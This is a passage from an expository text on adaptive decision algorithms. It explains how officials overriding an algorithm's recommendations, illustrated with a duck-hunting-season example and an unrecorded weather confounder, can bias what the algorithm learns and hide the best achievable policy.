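Ganesaraman and Kosorok also followed groups of 2, 5 and 10 simulated patients through 246 decisions each, without resetting them. The best policy scores 4.31, and the median loss at the end was 0.045 with two patients and 0.008 with ten. Learning started slowly with two patients, as the first batch gave no usable value estimate in 80% of runs.

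### When officials overrule the algorithm

All these methods assume that people carry out the algorithm's decisions, or at least that the analyst knows the probability of each action. Hu and colleagues point out that when people override the algorithm, they disrupt the balance between exploration and reward, and the policy with the best average outcome may no longer be identifiable from the data.

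The original duck example shows how officials can reduce the agency's gain and hide information from it. Suppose an algorithm recommends the cautious policy, but officials toss a coin each time it recommends a closure and open the season if the coin lands heads. The gain falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The agency can still use the record to estimate correctly how often a closure leads to recovery, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the duck population.

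Now suppose half of all springs are wet. After a closure, a low population recovers with probability 0.45 in a wet spring and 0.05 in a dry one, which averages 0.25 as before. Officials open the season in every wet spring because the ducks seem to be doing well, and nobody records the weather. All the recorded closures are therefore from dry springs, and 5% of them succeed. An algorithm that learns from this record would recommend opening the season every year, for a gain of 0.2.

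This recommendation is correct as long as officials keep overruling it in wet springs, since recommending closures would yield only 0.18. If officials stopped overruling it, the cautious policy would yield 0.5. The best recommendation depends on how officials will respond to it, and the record contains no evidence that 0.5 is achievable.

Laber and colleagues also assume full compliance, but they suggest adding a model of which actions officials take in response to each recommendation. In the duck example, such a model could predict the 0.18, but finding the 0.5 would also require a record of the weather.

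Hu and colleagues propose extending Thompson sampling to handle changing limits on which actions are available. If officials declared in advance that they would never close the season when the population is high, the algorithm could leave out that option. This would not lower the achievable gain in the duck example, where closing in a high year is never the best choice. If they instead ruled out closures when the population is low, no algorithm could achieve a gain above 0.2.
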